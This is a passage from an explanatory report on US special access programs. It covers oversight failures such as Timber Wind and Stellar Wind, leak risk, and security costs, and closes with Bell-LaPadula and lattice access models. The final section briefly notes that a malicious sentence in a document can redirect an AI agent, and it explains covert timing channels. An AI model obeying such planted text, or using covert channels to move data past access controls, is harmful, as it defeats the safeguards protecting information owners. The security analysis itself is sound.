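- **To keep the Soviet Union from developing countermeasures or a similar rocket.** The United States had already explored nuclear rockets in the 1960s and 1970s, and open publications had discussed them since 1960.
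- **To gain a decisive technical lead.** The agency's director expected a working propulsion system within three to five years. Experts estimated that the technology would need 17 years to mature.

None of this explained why ordinary controls would fail. Nuclear secrets also had their own system of protection, Restricted Data, which the agency had used for its X-ray laser. Officials told the auditors that they had closely scrutinized the need for a SAP, but when the auditors asked for the paperwork, there was none.

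An official also gave the auditors a reason that was not in the request. Some people in the secretary's office had worried that the Soviet Union might see the project as a violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The auditors did not conclude that the project violated the treaty, but they objected to using a SAP to manage that worry because the president's order prohibited classifying information to conceal violations of law.

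The agency rejected the finding. It argued that nobody can prove ordinary security inadequate without trying it first, and that by the time it fails, the damage is done. The test does ask officials to predict a failure, which is difficult, but the agency's argument would justify a SAP for almost any secret. The agency also claimed that leaks despite the SAP proved ordinary controls would have failed, but one could equally conclude that the extra protection had not worked.

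Only 100 people knew of the project at the start, 12 of them from the Energy Department. The auditors concluded that the secrecy had limited debate about whether a nuclear interceptor was feasible and safe, what it would cost, and what else the technology could be used for. The project never went before the committee that was supposed to divide such work between the two departments. In January 1991 the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel reviewing the project at Congress's direction, recommended removing the project's SAP status to allow open debate. The board thought the technology had as much potential for NASA's long-range missions as for missile defense. The agency decided in May to end the special protection.

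Safety oversight seems to have worked much better. The Energy Department controlled the laboratory and had to approve every nuclear test there. When one experiment on the fuel produced unexplained results, the department let testing continue but ordered a review. The auditors found no evidence of illegal or improper tests. The department could oversee safety despite the secrecy because its specialists were inside the program and could stop a test.

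After the agency gave up the special protection, the Air Force took over the technology and put it under a provisional SAP, which it eventually dropped. In January 1992 the Air Force announced a nuclear propulsion project but did not acknowledge its connection to Timber Wind. Air Force officials told the auditors that they wanted to avoid the association because of a recent leak. The auditors objected that the president's order did not allow classification to prevent embarrassment.

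The audit began with a September 1991 letter to the inspector general from an outsider, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who had received information about the program from someone not authorized to share it. The auditors agreed with Aftergood that the Pentagon had overclassified the program, but they did not substantiate his claims that it had kept Congress poorly informed or had originally created the SAP to avoid controversy. Their draft was a SAP document, but after an Air Force security review they published the final version unclassified.

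Officials had already decided to lift the SAP by the time Aftergood wrote, so the decision can't be credited to the audit. But the audit did show how weak the original justification had been, five years after officials accepted it.

### One lawyer for a surveillance program

In October 2001 President Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain international communications without a court order if there was reason to think that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. The program, code-named Stellar Wind, also included other intelligence activities. The inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Pentagon, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence later examined it. Their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) describes the White House's tight control over access. Alberto Gonzales, then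 White House counsel, said that the president personally decided every request to read in someone who was not involved in operations.

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits, normally has several lawyers review each opinion. From October 2001 until May 2003, the White House gave only one of the office's lawyers, John Yoo, access to the program. It never gave access to his supervisor, Jay Bybee, who learned about Yoo's work on the program from the news. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the first authorization on the day he learned of the program. Yoo's first opinion dealing directly with the program came later, on November 2, 2001.

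Yoo argued that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the 1978 law on intelligence wiretaps, did not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security. His opinion did not mention a section of the act that allows warrantless surveillance for 15 days after Congress declares war. His successors thought this section suggested that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. Yoo's memos also omitted *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a leading Supreme Court case on the limits of presidential power, and misdescribed the scope of some of the program's other activities.

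Other lawyers noticed these problems soon after they got access. Patrick Philbin took over Yoo's role in 2003 and began raising concerns with Ashcroft in August. He then persuaded the vice president's counsel to read in Jack Goldsmith, who became head of the Office of Legal Counsel that October. In January 2004 the White House agreed to read in James Comey, the deputy attorney general, who shared their concerns. By March the three had concluded that some of the activities lacked legal support.

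On March 10 Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, took a new authorization to Ashcroft, who was in intensive care. Ashcroft told them that Comey was now acting attorney general. The next day the president renewed the program with Gonzales's certification instead of the attorney general's. Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters, and FBI director Robert Mueller drafted a letter withdrawing the FBI from the program and warning that he might resign. On March 17 the president modified some activities and stopped others that the Justice Department considered unlawful.

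The Justice Department's inspector general called relying on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate" and concluded that the White House's limits on access had undermined the department's legal work. This case is the strongest evidence, among those here, that a compartment itself caused harm. A second reader with ordinary access to law books could have found the missing section of the act.

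A review by more lawyers might still have reached a similar legal conclusion in 2001. Goldsmith and Philbin did not reject the whole program, and their May 2004 opinion defended what remained of it on the ground that Congress had authorized military force against al-Qaeda. The White House might also have chosen reviewers who agreed with Yoo. The Justice Department's inspector general could not determine how hard Ashcroft had pressed for more lawyers to be read in, because Ashcroft declined to be interviewed.

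Other checks were weaker or addressed different problems:

- **NSA reviewers** sampled files on the people the agency was targeting, to see whether the evidence supported each choice. The NSA's inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse. This check could show whether staff were obeying the president's authorization, but not whether the authorization was lawful.
- **Congressional leaders** and some staff received 17 briefings before the press revealed part of the program in December 2005. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA for most of that time, said that no one at the briefings ever suggested stopping it. On March 10, 2004 the White House called in eight leaders to discuss its dispute with the Justice Department, but invited nobody from that department. Gonzales later said they had agreed that the program should continue, which three Democrats who attended denied.
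- **The court that approves intelligence wiretaps** had only one judge at a time with access, its presiding judge, until January 2006. The restriction overloaded that judge and the few cleared Justice Department lawyers who dealt with the court.
- **Terrorism prosecutors** had no access until mid-2004. The Justice Department therefore lacked advice from the lawyers best placed to judge whether the program held information that it owed to criminal defendants.

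The Justice Department's inspector general found that the program generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work, but senior intelligence officials valued it more highly. Much of the evidence for both views was still classified in 2009. The inspector general's office later released parts of the fuller report because The New York Times sued for it.

### Missing paperwork and missing money

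Oversight can also fail in less dramatic ways. In 1986 GAO examined a contract that the Pentagon had "carved out" of the normal inspection system because it involved a SAP. A government security representative worked at the plant full time, but control over classified documents still deteriorated. The representative had too much other security work and little experience with information security. GAO thought this might not have happened if the Defense Investigative Service, which normally inspected the Pentagon's contractors, had checked the documents twice a year.

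GAO concluded that these contracts needed independent oversight. The plan to move the remaining SAP contracts to the services and agencies by 2029 would make oversight less independent. The new inspectors may well be better trained than the representative was, but the 1986 case suggests that having someone on site can't replace an outside inspection.

Yellow Fruit was a small Army unit that provided security for other secret Army operations in the early 1980s. In 1983 one of its own members reported suspicions about its spending. The Army disbanded the unit, and courts-martial followed.

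### Can an investigator search every compartment?

In all these cases, investigators knew which program to examine, but the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office had to look for programs that might not exist. The Pentagon set up the office in 2022 to study unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the official term for UFOs. Some witnesses had claimed that the government was secretly taking apart and copying alien spacecraft, and Congress ordered a history of the government's involvement with UAP.

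The All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office's *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024) was the first volume of the office's findings. According to a Pentagon statement quoted in The Black Vault's *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement*, the office searched classified and unclassified archives, conducted dozens of interviews, and worked with the officials who oversee SAPs and the intelligence agencies' own compartments.

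The Pentagon office found no evidence of alien technology. Air & Space Magazine's *U.S. Has ‘No Evidence’ of Alien Technology, New Pentagon Report Finds* reports that the office concluded the programs witnesses had named either did not exist, were real secret programs unrelated to aliens, or traced back to an "unwarranted and disestablished program". The office also revealed a proposal called Kona Blue to look into copying alien technology. The Department of Homeland Security rejected it for lack of merit, according to Universe Today's *Pentagon Report Rules Out UFO Cover-Up, But the Debate Goes On*.

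The investigators must have had access to some real compartments, because they matched witnesses' stories to programs that they described as authentic and highly sensitive. This kind of search works best when a witness gives a name, a place or a contractor that investigators can check against official records. It is much less able to rule out a program that officials never registered. The office also had to rely on the SAP system's own overseers, who would be among the suspects in any cover-up. Its findings make the specific stories very unlikely, but no search of this kind could prove that it had covered every compartment.

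Some critics objected to the report's scope, a complaint that would stand even if the office had perfect access. The Debrief argued that Congress had asked for a history of UAP themselves, including sightings, and that the office had instead summarized earlier, flawed government investigations. The office planned a second volume, due around June 2024. A year later, Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon spread UFO disinformation to protect classified projects* still listed it as forthcoming.

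### The false briefings

In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal's *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America's UFO Mythology* offered an explanation for some of the witnesses' beliefs. It reported that for decades, certain new commanders of the Air Force's most secret programs had received a false briefing as a kind of hazing. Briefers showed them a photograph of what looked like a flying saucer and described it as an "antigravity maneuvering vehicle", according to the passage quoted in Law in Action's *Why U.S. Government Invented the UFOs*. Many never learned that it was fake. The secretary of defense's office reportedly ordered the practice to stop in the spring of 2023.

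*Yankee Blue*, a discussion thread on the forum Metabunk, quotes another passage in which an official says that "hundreds and hundreds" of people were involved and had signed secrecy agreements. The Air Force asked the UAP office to leave the finding out of its public report, even though Sean Kirkpatrick, the office's director, had already briefed lawmakers on it. The Journal concluded that the Pentagon omitted facts both to protect real secrets and to avoid embarrassment.

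No public document confirms the story. The Air Force's investigative office said in June 2025 that it had no records of the practice, according to The Black Vault. The Black Vault's *Pentagon Denies Existence of “Yankee Blue” Memo Reported by Wall Street Journal* reports that in September, in response to another request, the secretary's office denied having any record of the 2023 memo. An opinion piece in The Hill, *Did the Pentagon spread false UFO stories?*, was also skeptical. A failed records search is weak evidence that something never happened, particularly in programs this secret, but without records the story depends on what current and former officials told two reporters. The practice is plausible, though its scale is harder to judge.

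If the account is right, the false briefings worked because of the same features that make a SAP secure. A new commander hears something astonishing from an official source, signs an agreement never to discuss it, and has nobody to ask about it. Some of the men had not told even their wives before investigators approached them. The omission also needlessly damaged the UAP office's credibility, because explaining why honest officers believed in a secret alien project would have strengthened its case.

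### Harm from compartments and harm from bad management

The cases differ in how much of the harm secrecy caused. The third column below is a judgment about what would probably have happened under ordinary classification.

| Case | Who lacked access when it mattered | Would the problem have arisen anyway? | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-12 | The Pentagon's contract cost analysts | Yes, though probably for less time | A review of several aircraft, then the companies' admission |
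| Timber Wind | Most outside experts on nuclear rockets | The technical optimism, perhaps; the lack of debate, probably not | A science panel, then an outsider's complaint |
| Stellar Wind | Nearly all the lawyers who would normally review an opinion | The legal dispute, perhaps; the basic errors, probably not | A change of lawyers |
| The 1986 contract | The regular contractor inspectors | Possibly, but for less time | A GAO review |
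| False briefings, if the reports are right | Anyone the officers could have asked | Probably not on this scale | The UAP investigation |

The A-12 was mostly an ordinary procurement failure that secrecy prolonged. Abba notes that overruns recurred across defense programs and often came to light too late to fix. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* lists excessive secrecy among several causes, including overoptimistic contractors and officials reluctant to contradict their superiors. Opening the program to scrutiny earlier would have helped only if someone senior had been willing to act on the figures.

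A reviewer therefore needs more than access to a program. Christle had access and expertise but could not stop the Navy from ordering more aircraft. The security representative at the plant had access but not enough time or training. The checks that changed something were backed by leverage. The Energy Department could refuse to run a nuclear test, and the Justice Department's lawyers could resign along with much of the department's leadership.

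In both the A-12 and Stellar Wind, the reviewers also needed an insider's help before they could begin. An acquisition official got Christle's office access to the A-12, and Philbin persuaded the vice president's counsel to admit Goldsmith to Stellar Wind. The inspectors general found that the national intelligence director's oversight staff did not get timely access to Stellar Wind either. An overseer who must wait for the program's managers to grant access is likely to start late, even if nobody is deliberately obstructing.

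These cases don't show how often oversight fails, because they are a biased sample. They reached the public through leaks, lawsuits, congressional demands or a collapse too expensive to hide. The sample omits failures that nobody noticed or leaked, as well as successes in which an inspector quietly stopped a bad project. Large or sensational programs are also more likely to attract an inquiry than a small sub-compartment that wastes a few million dollars.

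The sample is also old. The A-12, Timber Wind and the carved-out contract all date from the 1980s, when the Pentagon was still refusing to give Congress information it needed for oversight. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) found that oversight of secret weapons programs had since increased. The current rules, with yearly reviews and a central register, would make some of the old failures harder to repeat. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they have, because the public has seen little more than the titles of the inspector general's two classified evaluations of December 2025.

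## Does restricting knowledge keep secrets, and what does it cost?

Officials who create compartments accept slower oversight because they expect secrets to be better kept. When fewer people know a secret, fewer can betray it, and anyone who does can reveal only what they had access to. If a secret leaks, investigators also have fewer suspects.

### The arithmetic of a short list

Suppose that each person who knows a secret has the same chance, p, of leaking it in a given year, and that no one's behavior affects anyone else's. The chance that one person keeps the secret is 1 − p, so the chance that all n people keep it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. The rates in this table are invented.

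| Chance that a given person leaks in a year | At least one leak among 50 people | At least one leak among 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 4.9% |

At the highest rate, a secret shared with 50 people is fairly safe for a year, but one shared with 5,000 almost certainly leaks. Over ten years, even the secret shared with 50 people has about a 39% chance of leaking.

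In practice, some people are more likely to leak than others. Suppose one of the 50 has a 5% chance of leaking and the other 49 have none. The average risk per person is still 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a leak is still about 5%, but removing the other 49 would not reduce it. An approver who trims the list without knowing who is risky may lose useful engineers without making a leak less likely. People also differ in how much they can leak, and a network administrator can often copy far more than an engineer.

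The risks aren't independent either, because people in the same program share managers, computers and grievances. Suppose half of all programs have good managers and never leak, while in the other half each person has a 1 in 500 chance of leaking each year. The average is again 1 in 1,000. For a program of 50 people, the chance of a leak barely changes, but for one of 5,000 it falls from 99% to 50%. The formula therefore overstates the risk of a long list when leaks have shared causes. But a program of 5,000 in the half that leaks would have about ten leakers a year.

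Secrets can be lost even when no one is disloyal. A foreign intelligence service that breaks into a program's server gets the files whether 50 people or 5,000 had passwords.

Heavy use of secrecy may also make people more careless. *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's 1997 report, quotes Justice Potter Stewart's observation that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified." If officials put trivial facts into compartments, staff may stop taking the rules seriously, and p will rise as n falls.

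### What compartments kept from spies

David Greenglass, an Army machinist, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, both passed secrets to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Greenglass knew mainly about the parts made in the workshop and supplied rough sketches. Fuchs took part in the scientists' discussions and supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Compartments limited what Greenglass could betray but did little to limit Fuchs, because he needed to understand how the parts worked together.

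Aldrich Ames, a CIA counterintelligence officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, had a similar advantage. His job required him to know who was spying on the Soviet Union for the United States, so the need-to-know rule could not have stopped him. He betrayed nearly all of those agents, and the Soviet authorities executed at least ten.

The Ames case also shows the limits of a short list of suspects. In 1991 investigators listed about 200 people who had had access to the betrayed cases and picked out fewer than 30, including Ames, for closer attention. They did not arrest him until February 1994. In the search for another mole, a list of people with access led the FBI to spend years investigating Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer. The spy was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, whom the bureau identified only after buying a file from a former Russian intelligence officer.

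Ames and Hanssen mostly betrayed intelligence secrets, but Noshir Gowadia's case involved technology from a SAP, the B-2 stealth bomber. Gowadia helped design the bomber's propulsion system and left its manufacturer, Northrop, in 1986. In 2010 a jury convicted him of crimes that included helping China design an exhaust nozzle to make a cruise missile harder to detect. Ending a person's access to a program doesn't remove the knowledge they gained from it.

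Separate networks seem to have limited the damage from Chelsea Manning's leak. In 2010 Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents, most of them from the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNet), the military's network for information up to Secret. None of the roughly 250,000 diplomatic cables was Top Secret, because SIPRNet doesn't carry Top Secret material. But Manning could also use a Top Secret network, so the damage also depended on what Manning chose to take.

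### Secrets that got out of their compartments

Stellar Wind, a tightly held surveillance program, stayed out of the press for about four years. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who had not been read in, then helped expose it. He realized there was something to find because of the restrictions themselves, when he noticed that certain wiretap cases followed a special route reserved for the attorney general and the chief judge of the surveillance court.

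Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked as a systems administrator, later leaked a draft of the NSA inspector general's report on the same program. He wrote that someone had left the draft on a system outside its compartment. If he is right, the compartment failed because of a filing mistake, despite years of careful decisions about whom to admit.

Admitting only suitable people to a SAP also does not stop them from discussing its secrets on the wrong computer. In July 2016, FBI director James Comey announced the results of an investigation into the private email server that Hillary Clinton had used as secretary of state. Seven email chains concerned matters that were classified as Top Secret and belonged to a SAP when the emails were sent. Investigators found no direct evidence that anyone had hacked the server, but Comey said they would probably not have seen such evidence if someone had.

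### What a long silence shows

Secret aircraft are the best-known successes. The F-117 flew for seven years before the Air Force acknowledged it. Tacit Blue, an experimental stealth aircraft, flew from 1982 to 1985, and the Air Force did not reveal it until 1996. Boeing's Bird of Prey first flew in 1996 and remained secret until 2002. A program can evidently employ many engineers, mechanics and pilots and still keep its design out of the newspapers for years.

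The F-117's design stayed more secret than its existence. Enthusiasts had guessed that a stealth fighter existed, and by 1986 a toy company was selling a model of a supposed "F-19", but the model had smooth curves instead of the real aircraft's flat panels.

Congress made a similar distinction for the B-2 and two other weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, lawmakers declared that the Pentagon could disclose unclassified data about all three without harming national security. In December 1988, the Air Force released a cost estimate for the B-2, which gives an enemy little help in detecting the bomber.

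These cases can't show how often compartments work. The public learns about successes only when the government chooses to reveal them, and about spies only when somebody catches them. A foreign government may also know a secret that the press has never reported. Ames spied for almost nine years before his arrest, and Hanssen spied on and off for more than 20.

Even with a complete record, it would be hard to tell whether compartments were what kept a secret, because people in SAPs also go through extra vetting and work in guarded rooms, and many ordinary Top Secret documents never leak either. There is fairly good evidence that compartments limit what someone outside them, or in a narrow job, can betray, but much weaker evidence on how many leaks they prevent altogether.

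### How many programs, and at what expense

The costs are easier to document, mostly because two commissions investigated them in the 1990s. The Joint Security Commission wrote *Redefining Security* (1994) at the request of the secretary of defense and the director of central intelligence. Its chapter *Classification Management* reports more than 100 Pentagon SAPs, many with compartments and sub-compartments, and over 300 SCI compartments, down from more than 800. Three years later the Moynihan Commission put the number of approved Pentagon SAPs at about 150, down from 200 in the late 1980s, without counting what it called "SAPs within SAPs." The exact number was classified. Those totals can't be compared with any current one, because compartments now count as SAPs too.

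According to the Joint Security Commission, officials moved more information into compartments during the 1980s because they thought the normal classification rules did too little to enforce need to know. Each program manager could then write separate security rules.

In *Understanding Security Costs*, another chapter of the same report, the commission estimated direct security costs as a share of total operating costs:

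| Kind of program | Direct security costs |
|---|---|
| Unclassified | 0.5–1% |
| Acknowledged or collateral | 1–3% |
| Unacknowledged | 3–10% |

For the fictional jammer, which costs $60 million a year and is unacknowledged, that would mean $1.8 million to $6 million for security. An acknowledged program of the same size would spend $600,000 to $1.8 million. One SAP manager estimated that the share was as high as 40%, which would be $24 million for the jammer. The commission concluded that nobody had a good grasp of what security cost. It also suspected that the hidden losses, such as wasted time and missed opportunities, might be very large.

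It describes one contractor whose employees regularly had to visit a site near Boston. Their SAP manager made them change planes at an intermediate stop so that nobody would connect the company with the site. Another contractor had more than 300 secure lines and 200 "sterile" telephones, which hid its links with the government. A third needed to move 170 employees to a contract for the Defense Intelligence Agency. All of them had clearances on record, but the agency insisted on new forms and new clearance decisions, and after six months it had processed only 32 people.

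Security rules also varied for no obvious reason. The Moynihan Commission met a contractor's security officer who brought a thick stack of forms from different SAP managers, many of which required the same information. Several later reforms, including common entry requirements and credit for existing approvals, address this problem.

### Duplicated work and unused weapons

The Joint Security Commission found two military services and the Energy Department working on the same technological application under different levels of protection. One service had a Top Secret SAP with guards authorized to use deadly force. The other had a Secret SAP with little more than strict need-to-know rules, and the Energy Department used ordinary Secret classification. The three managers knew about one another's work but refused to agree on a common standard. A spy would presumably have tried the least protected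 program first, so the most expensive precautions may have added little security.

When a program is unacknowledged, other researchers may unknowingly repeat its work, and the government may pay for the same technology several times. The commission also found SAP managers who would not lift their controls even when open research had made comparable advances. But it praised the Pentagon for coordinating its many stealth programs, so duplication was not inevitable.

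Secrecy can also save time. People told the commission that officials created SAPs partly to streamline purchasing and speed up development. The F-117 flew less than three years after the Air Force approved its full development, and a small team with few outside reviewers probably helped. But having few outside reviewers can also let a failing project continue, as the A-12 showed.

The most serious harm may be that commanders can't use weapons they don't know about. In 1994 the Pentagon had no effective procedure for briefing combatant commanders on all the secret systems meant for them. Even commanders who had been briefed often could not use the information in their war plans because the restrictions were so tight. A senior officer on the Joint Staff told the commission that the military treated some capabilities as "pearls too precious to wear." During the Gulf War, another officer regularly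 flew two captains to US bases in Europe, where they got intelligence released from its compartments and carried back as much paper as they could.

The commission wanted a small office with access to every program to tell commanders what was coming well before it was ready. Thirty years later, the Pentagon's 2024 rule on informing commands 36 months ahead has the same aim.

The commission also thought the programs protected too much. A general compared the system to using a hundred players to guard every blade of grass on a baseball field, when four could protect home plate. The commission proposed identifying the critical facts, putting them in as few compartments as possible and releasing the rest. Intelligence agencies did something like this with satellite pictures. The Moynihan Commission reported that since 1995 they had issued an estimated 95% of one major kind of imagery at the Secret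 level, after holding it in a compartment. Far more soldiers could then use it, because relatively few had clearances above Secret.

### After September 11

The 9/11 Commission examined how the government had missed the attacks, and its 2004 report gave critics of compartments their strongest example. It concluded that security rules encouraged overclassification and excessive compartments between agencies. *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy*, an article from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, welcomed this finding.

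Restrictions that people misunderstand can block more information than intended. In June 2001, an FBI analyst met colleagues who were investigating the bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole*. The analyst knew of NSA reports about Khalid al-Mihdhar, who later helped hijack one of the planes on September 11, but thought their handling restrictions forbade sharing them with criminal investigators. The analyst could have asked the NSA for permission. This case is more about confusion over intelligence rules than about a Pentagon SAP.

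Agencies then shared more widely, and the State Department made its cables available on SIPRNet. After Manning's leak in 2010, the department cut its cable database off from the network. The government had responded first to a failure to share information and then to a failure to protect it, but it could not learn from either case how much sharing was right on average.

### Moving space programs down

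The clearest recent attempt to loosen the rules has been in space programs. In February 2023, John Plumb, the space policy official, said the number of SAPs had "kind of spiraled out of control," according to Breaking Defense's *‘Out of control’* (2023). Congress had ordered a review of every Space Force program to see which could move to a lower classification, but by April 2023 the results were a year late, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Can’t They Declassify the Space Force?* reported.

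Deputy Secretary Hicks signed the new space policy at the end of 2023. At a Senate hearing in May 2024, Frank Calvelli, who was in charge of buying space systems for the Air Force, said it replaced a written policy from 2004 that had put most space activities into SAPs (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Space Activities*, 2024). He planned to have a strategy ready that fall for moving the "vast majority" of programs to ordinary Top Secret and Secret classification. He told senators that SAP channels only caused "stovepipes," closed lines of work that don't share information.

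Officials gave several reasons for the change:

- Commanders could plan with the systems and combine them with forces on land, at sea and in the air.
- Allies and companies could learn what the Pentagon had and what it needed. Air Marshal Paul Godfrey, a British officer working with the Space Force, said that allies with small budgets risked duplicating systems they had never heard of.
- Some officers thought a secret weapon could not deter anyone. John Hyten, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was among those who made this argument.

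The policy did not aim for greater openness to the public. Plumb told Breaking Defense that making things unclassified was not a great concern, and the policy itself is classified.

In December 2024 General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said that no American space system had yet completed the process, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Despite New Policy, Space Force Remains Stymied by Classification* (2024). Staff had to move each program's information from one set of networks to another, which Whiting called "not trivial work." Compartments are apparently much easier to create than to dismantle, so officials should consider the work of dismantling one before they create it.

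### September 2026

On September 14, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons." *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (Albon, 2026) called this the Pentagon's most direct acknowledgment yet of offensive capabilities in space. Meink said the wording was deliberate, but he did not disclose what the weapons were or how many existed (DefenseScoop, *Meink*, 2026).

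The announcement did not indicate whether the weapons belonged to a SAP, but it follows Hyten's logic, since China and Russia can now take the weapons into account without knowing how to defeat them. However, experts warned that disclosure might lead both countries to act more openly, according to Novelly (2026), in *US military has ‘on-orbit’ space weapons, Air Force Secretary reveals*.

Twelve days earlier, *Pentagon cuts access to classified information amid Iran war concerns* (Lamothe and Horton, 2026) had reported that the Pentagon removed decades of documents associated with the Secretary of Defense Orders Book from a portal on SIPRNet. The book records where ships, units and weapons are and whether they are available. Senior officers also use it to register formal reservations about orders they will still carry out.

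The removal followed a Washington Post story about the August 14 edition, in which several commanders had objected to plans for continuing operations against Iran. The Jerusalem Post reported that they included the heads of US forces in Europe, Latin America and the Pacific, and the chief of naval operations. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell did not dispute the removal but declined to discuss how the department manages access to the book. He said such decisions were meant to protect missions and called formal objections "standard."

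There is a reasonable security case for the change, because the locations of American forces during a war are valuable to an enemy, and keeping them on a network open to so many people is risky. But press-freedom advocates suspect a political motive, as in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The Iran war is unpopular. Hegseth thinks more secrecy will help*. The timing somewhat supports their suspicion, as does the removal of decades of old documents, which would reveal little about where ships are now.

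The removal may help prevent another leak if a junior user of the network talked to the Post. If the source was someone close to the commanders, that person probably still has access.

Restricting access to the documents would burden the staff who move aircraft and weapons between commands and need current information to do it quickly. A former defense official who used to review the documents told the Post that taking them off SIPRNet or moving them to a more highly classified system would "dramatically reduce" the number of people with direct access. The official said staff might still be able to get the information, but it would be harder and could slow them down.

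## How do computers enforce compartments, and what changes when the reader is an AI model?

Taking a document off SIPRNet hides it from everyone who has access only to that network, whatever other approvals they hold. A computer that stores several compartments needs a more precise way to control access. The usual method dates from the early 1970s, when the Air Force paid MITRE, a nonprofit research company, to work out what would make a shared computer secure. Every file and every user has a label, and the computer compares the two before it opens a file. This method works less well with AI models, because a model blends whatever it reads into its answers, and a malicious sentence in a document can change what an AI agent does.

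### Labels and two rules

A label consists of a level, such as Secret, and a set of compartments, such as {A, B}. One label *dominates* another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments. Top Secret {A, B} dominates Secret {B}, but Top Secret {A} does not because it lacks B.

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, built their definition of a secure system on this comparison. A program running for a user may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's. For a program S and a file O, that means:

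level(S) ≥ level(O) and compartments(S) ⊇ compartments(O)

Security staff call this rule "no read up." Bell and LaPadula proved that if a machine starts with no forbidden access, tests every new request against this rule and never changes a label, it will never allow forbidden access. They then showed that the proof still holds if administrators raise clearances, give people more compartments or lower the labels on files. They were concerned about changes in the opposite direction, such as lowering a clearance, but left that case unresolved. Such changes are common in SAPs, where a security officer may suspend somebody who has a file open.

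The read rule leaves an obvious gap. A program could read a Top Secret file and copy it into an Unclassified one, which anyone may then open. A second rule, "no write down," closes the gap. The MITRE papers call it the *-property, or star property, and Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, gave it a simple form. Each running program has a current label, which its user's label must dominate. The program may:

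- read files whose labels its own label dominates;
- edit files that have exactly its own label;
- add to files whose labels dominate its own.

Information can therefore move up or stay level, but it can't come down.

This rule restrains programs rather than people, because a loyal officer with every approval may still run software with a bug that copies data to the wrong place. But some programs must move information down, if only to release a declassified report, so Bell exempted "trusted" programs that someone has shown will not mix secrets improperly. Much of the system's security then depends on how good that demonstration was.

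The labels don't reproduce the SAP tree by themselves, because a set of compartments has no hierarchy. Abara oversees the fictional QUIET HARBOR umbrella, so Abara's label has to list all five sub-compartments. Someone has to add a sixth if officials create one, and remove the jammer's sub-compartment if the director exempts it from inheritance.

Bell pointed out that a file's name can itself be secret, and that it is stored in the folder containing the file. An Unclassified folder could therefore reveal the existence of an unacknowledged program to people who can't open anything in it, so folders need their own labels. Bell also required the label on anything in a folder to be at least as high as the folder's, since otherwise people could be allowed to open a file but not the folder containing it.

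### Combining two files

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out how to label information that comes from more than one source. The labels form a *lattice*, in which any two have a single lowest label that dominates both, called their *join*. The join has the higher of the two levels and all the compartments from both labels. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, treats Denning's axioms as a theoretical foundation for models such as Bell and LaPadula's.

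Suppose compartment A protects the decoy and compartment B protects the jammer. A planner writes a paper that draws on a Top Secret {A} file and a Secret {B} file. The paper's label combines the higher of the two levels with both compartments, so it is Top Secret {A, B}.

| Reader's label | Top Secret {A} file | Secret {B} file | Combined paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret {A, B} | Yes | Yes | Yes |
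| Top Secret {A} | Yes | No | No |
| Secret {A, B} | No | Yes | No |
| Top Secret, no compartments | No | No | No |

The third reader may see the jammer file but not the paper, even if nothing in the paper about the decoy is really Top Secret. The computer can't determine that, because it tracks only where the information came from.

The number of possible labels doubles with each added compartment. Ten compartments give 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets, because each compartment is either in a set or out of it. With four levels, counting Unclassified, that makes 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 labels. A computer doesn't need a list of them, because it can compare any two by checking the levels and then the sets. The labels are harder for people to manage, because a paper that draws on eight compartments may have almost no permitted readers, and somebody has to approve each reader eight times.

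### What the labels miss

**Labels tend to rise.** A join is never lower than the labels that went into it. Denning describes several early systems in which a file's label could never fall, even after someone replaced the contents with something harmless. On Multics, an influential shared computer system of the period, a user without special privilege could get rid of a label only by deleting the file, according to the *Multics Design Document MDD-002*. Material therefore collects under the highest labels until people review it and lower them. This kind of slow work held up the Pentagon's space programs.

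**Information can leak without a copy.** Denning's example is the instruction "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b starts at a number other than zero, anyone who looks at b afterward can tell whether a was zero, even if the computer never set b to 0. Denning called this an implicit flow, and a careful system can catch it by giving b the label of a whether or not b was set.

Covert channels are harder to control, and Denning's model leaves them out. For example, a program with access to a secret could keep the processor busy to signal a 1 and leave it idle to signal a 0. An Unclassified program on the same machine could read the message by timing its own work, without either program opening a forbidden file.

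**Harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined.** Denning describes a database with names in one class and salaries in another, and notes that a system can control the name-salary pairs separately. But somebody has to foresee that the pairs are sensitive. An engineer's travel booking and a notice closing a stretch of water might together reveal the date of the decoy's sea trial. Both are Unclassified, so their join, the label a system would give the combination, is Unclassified too.

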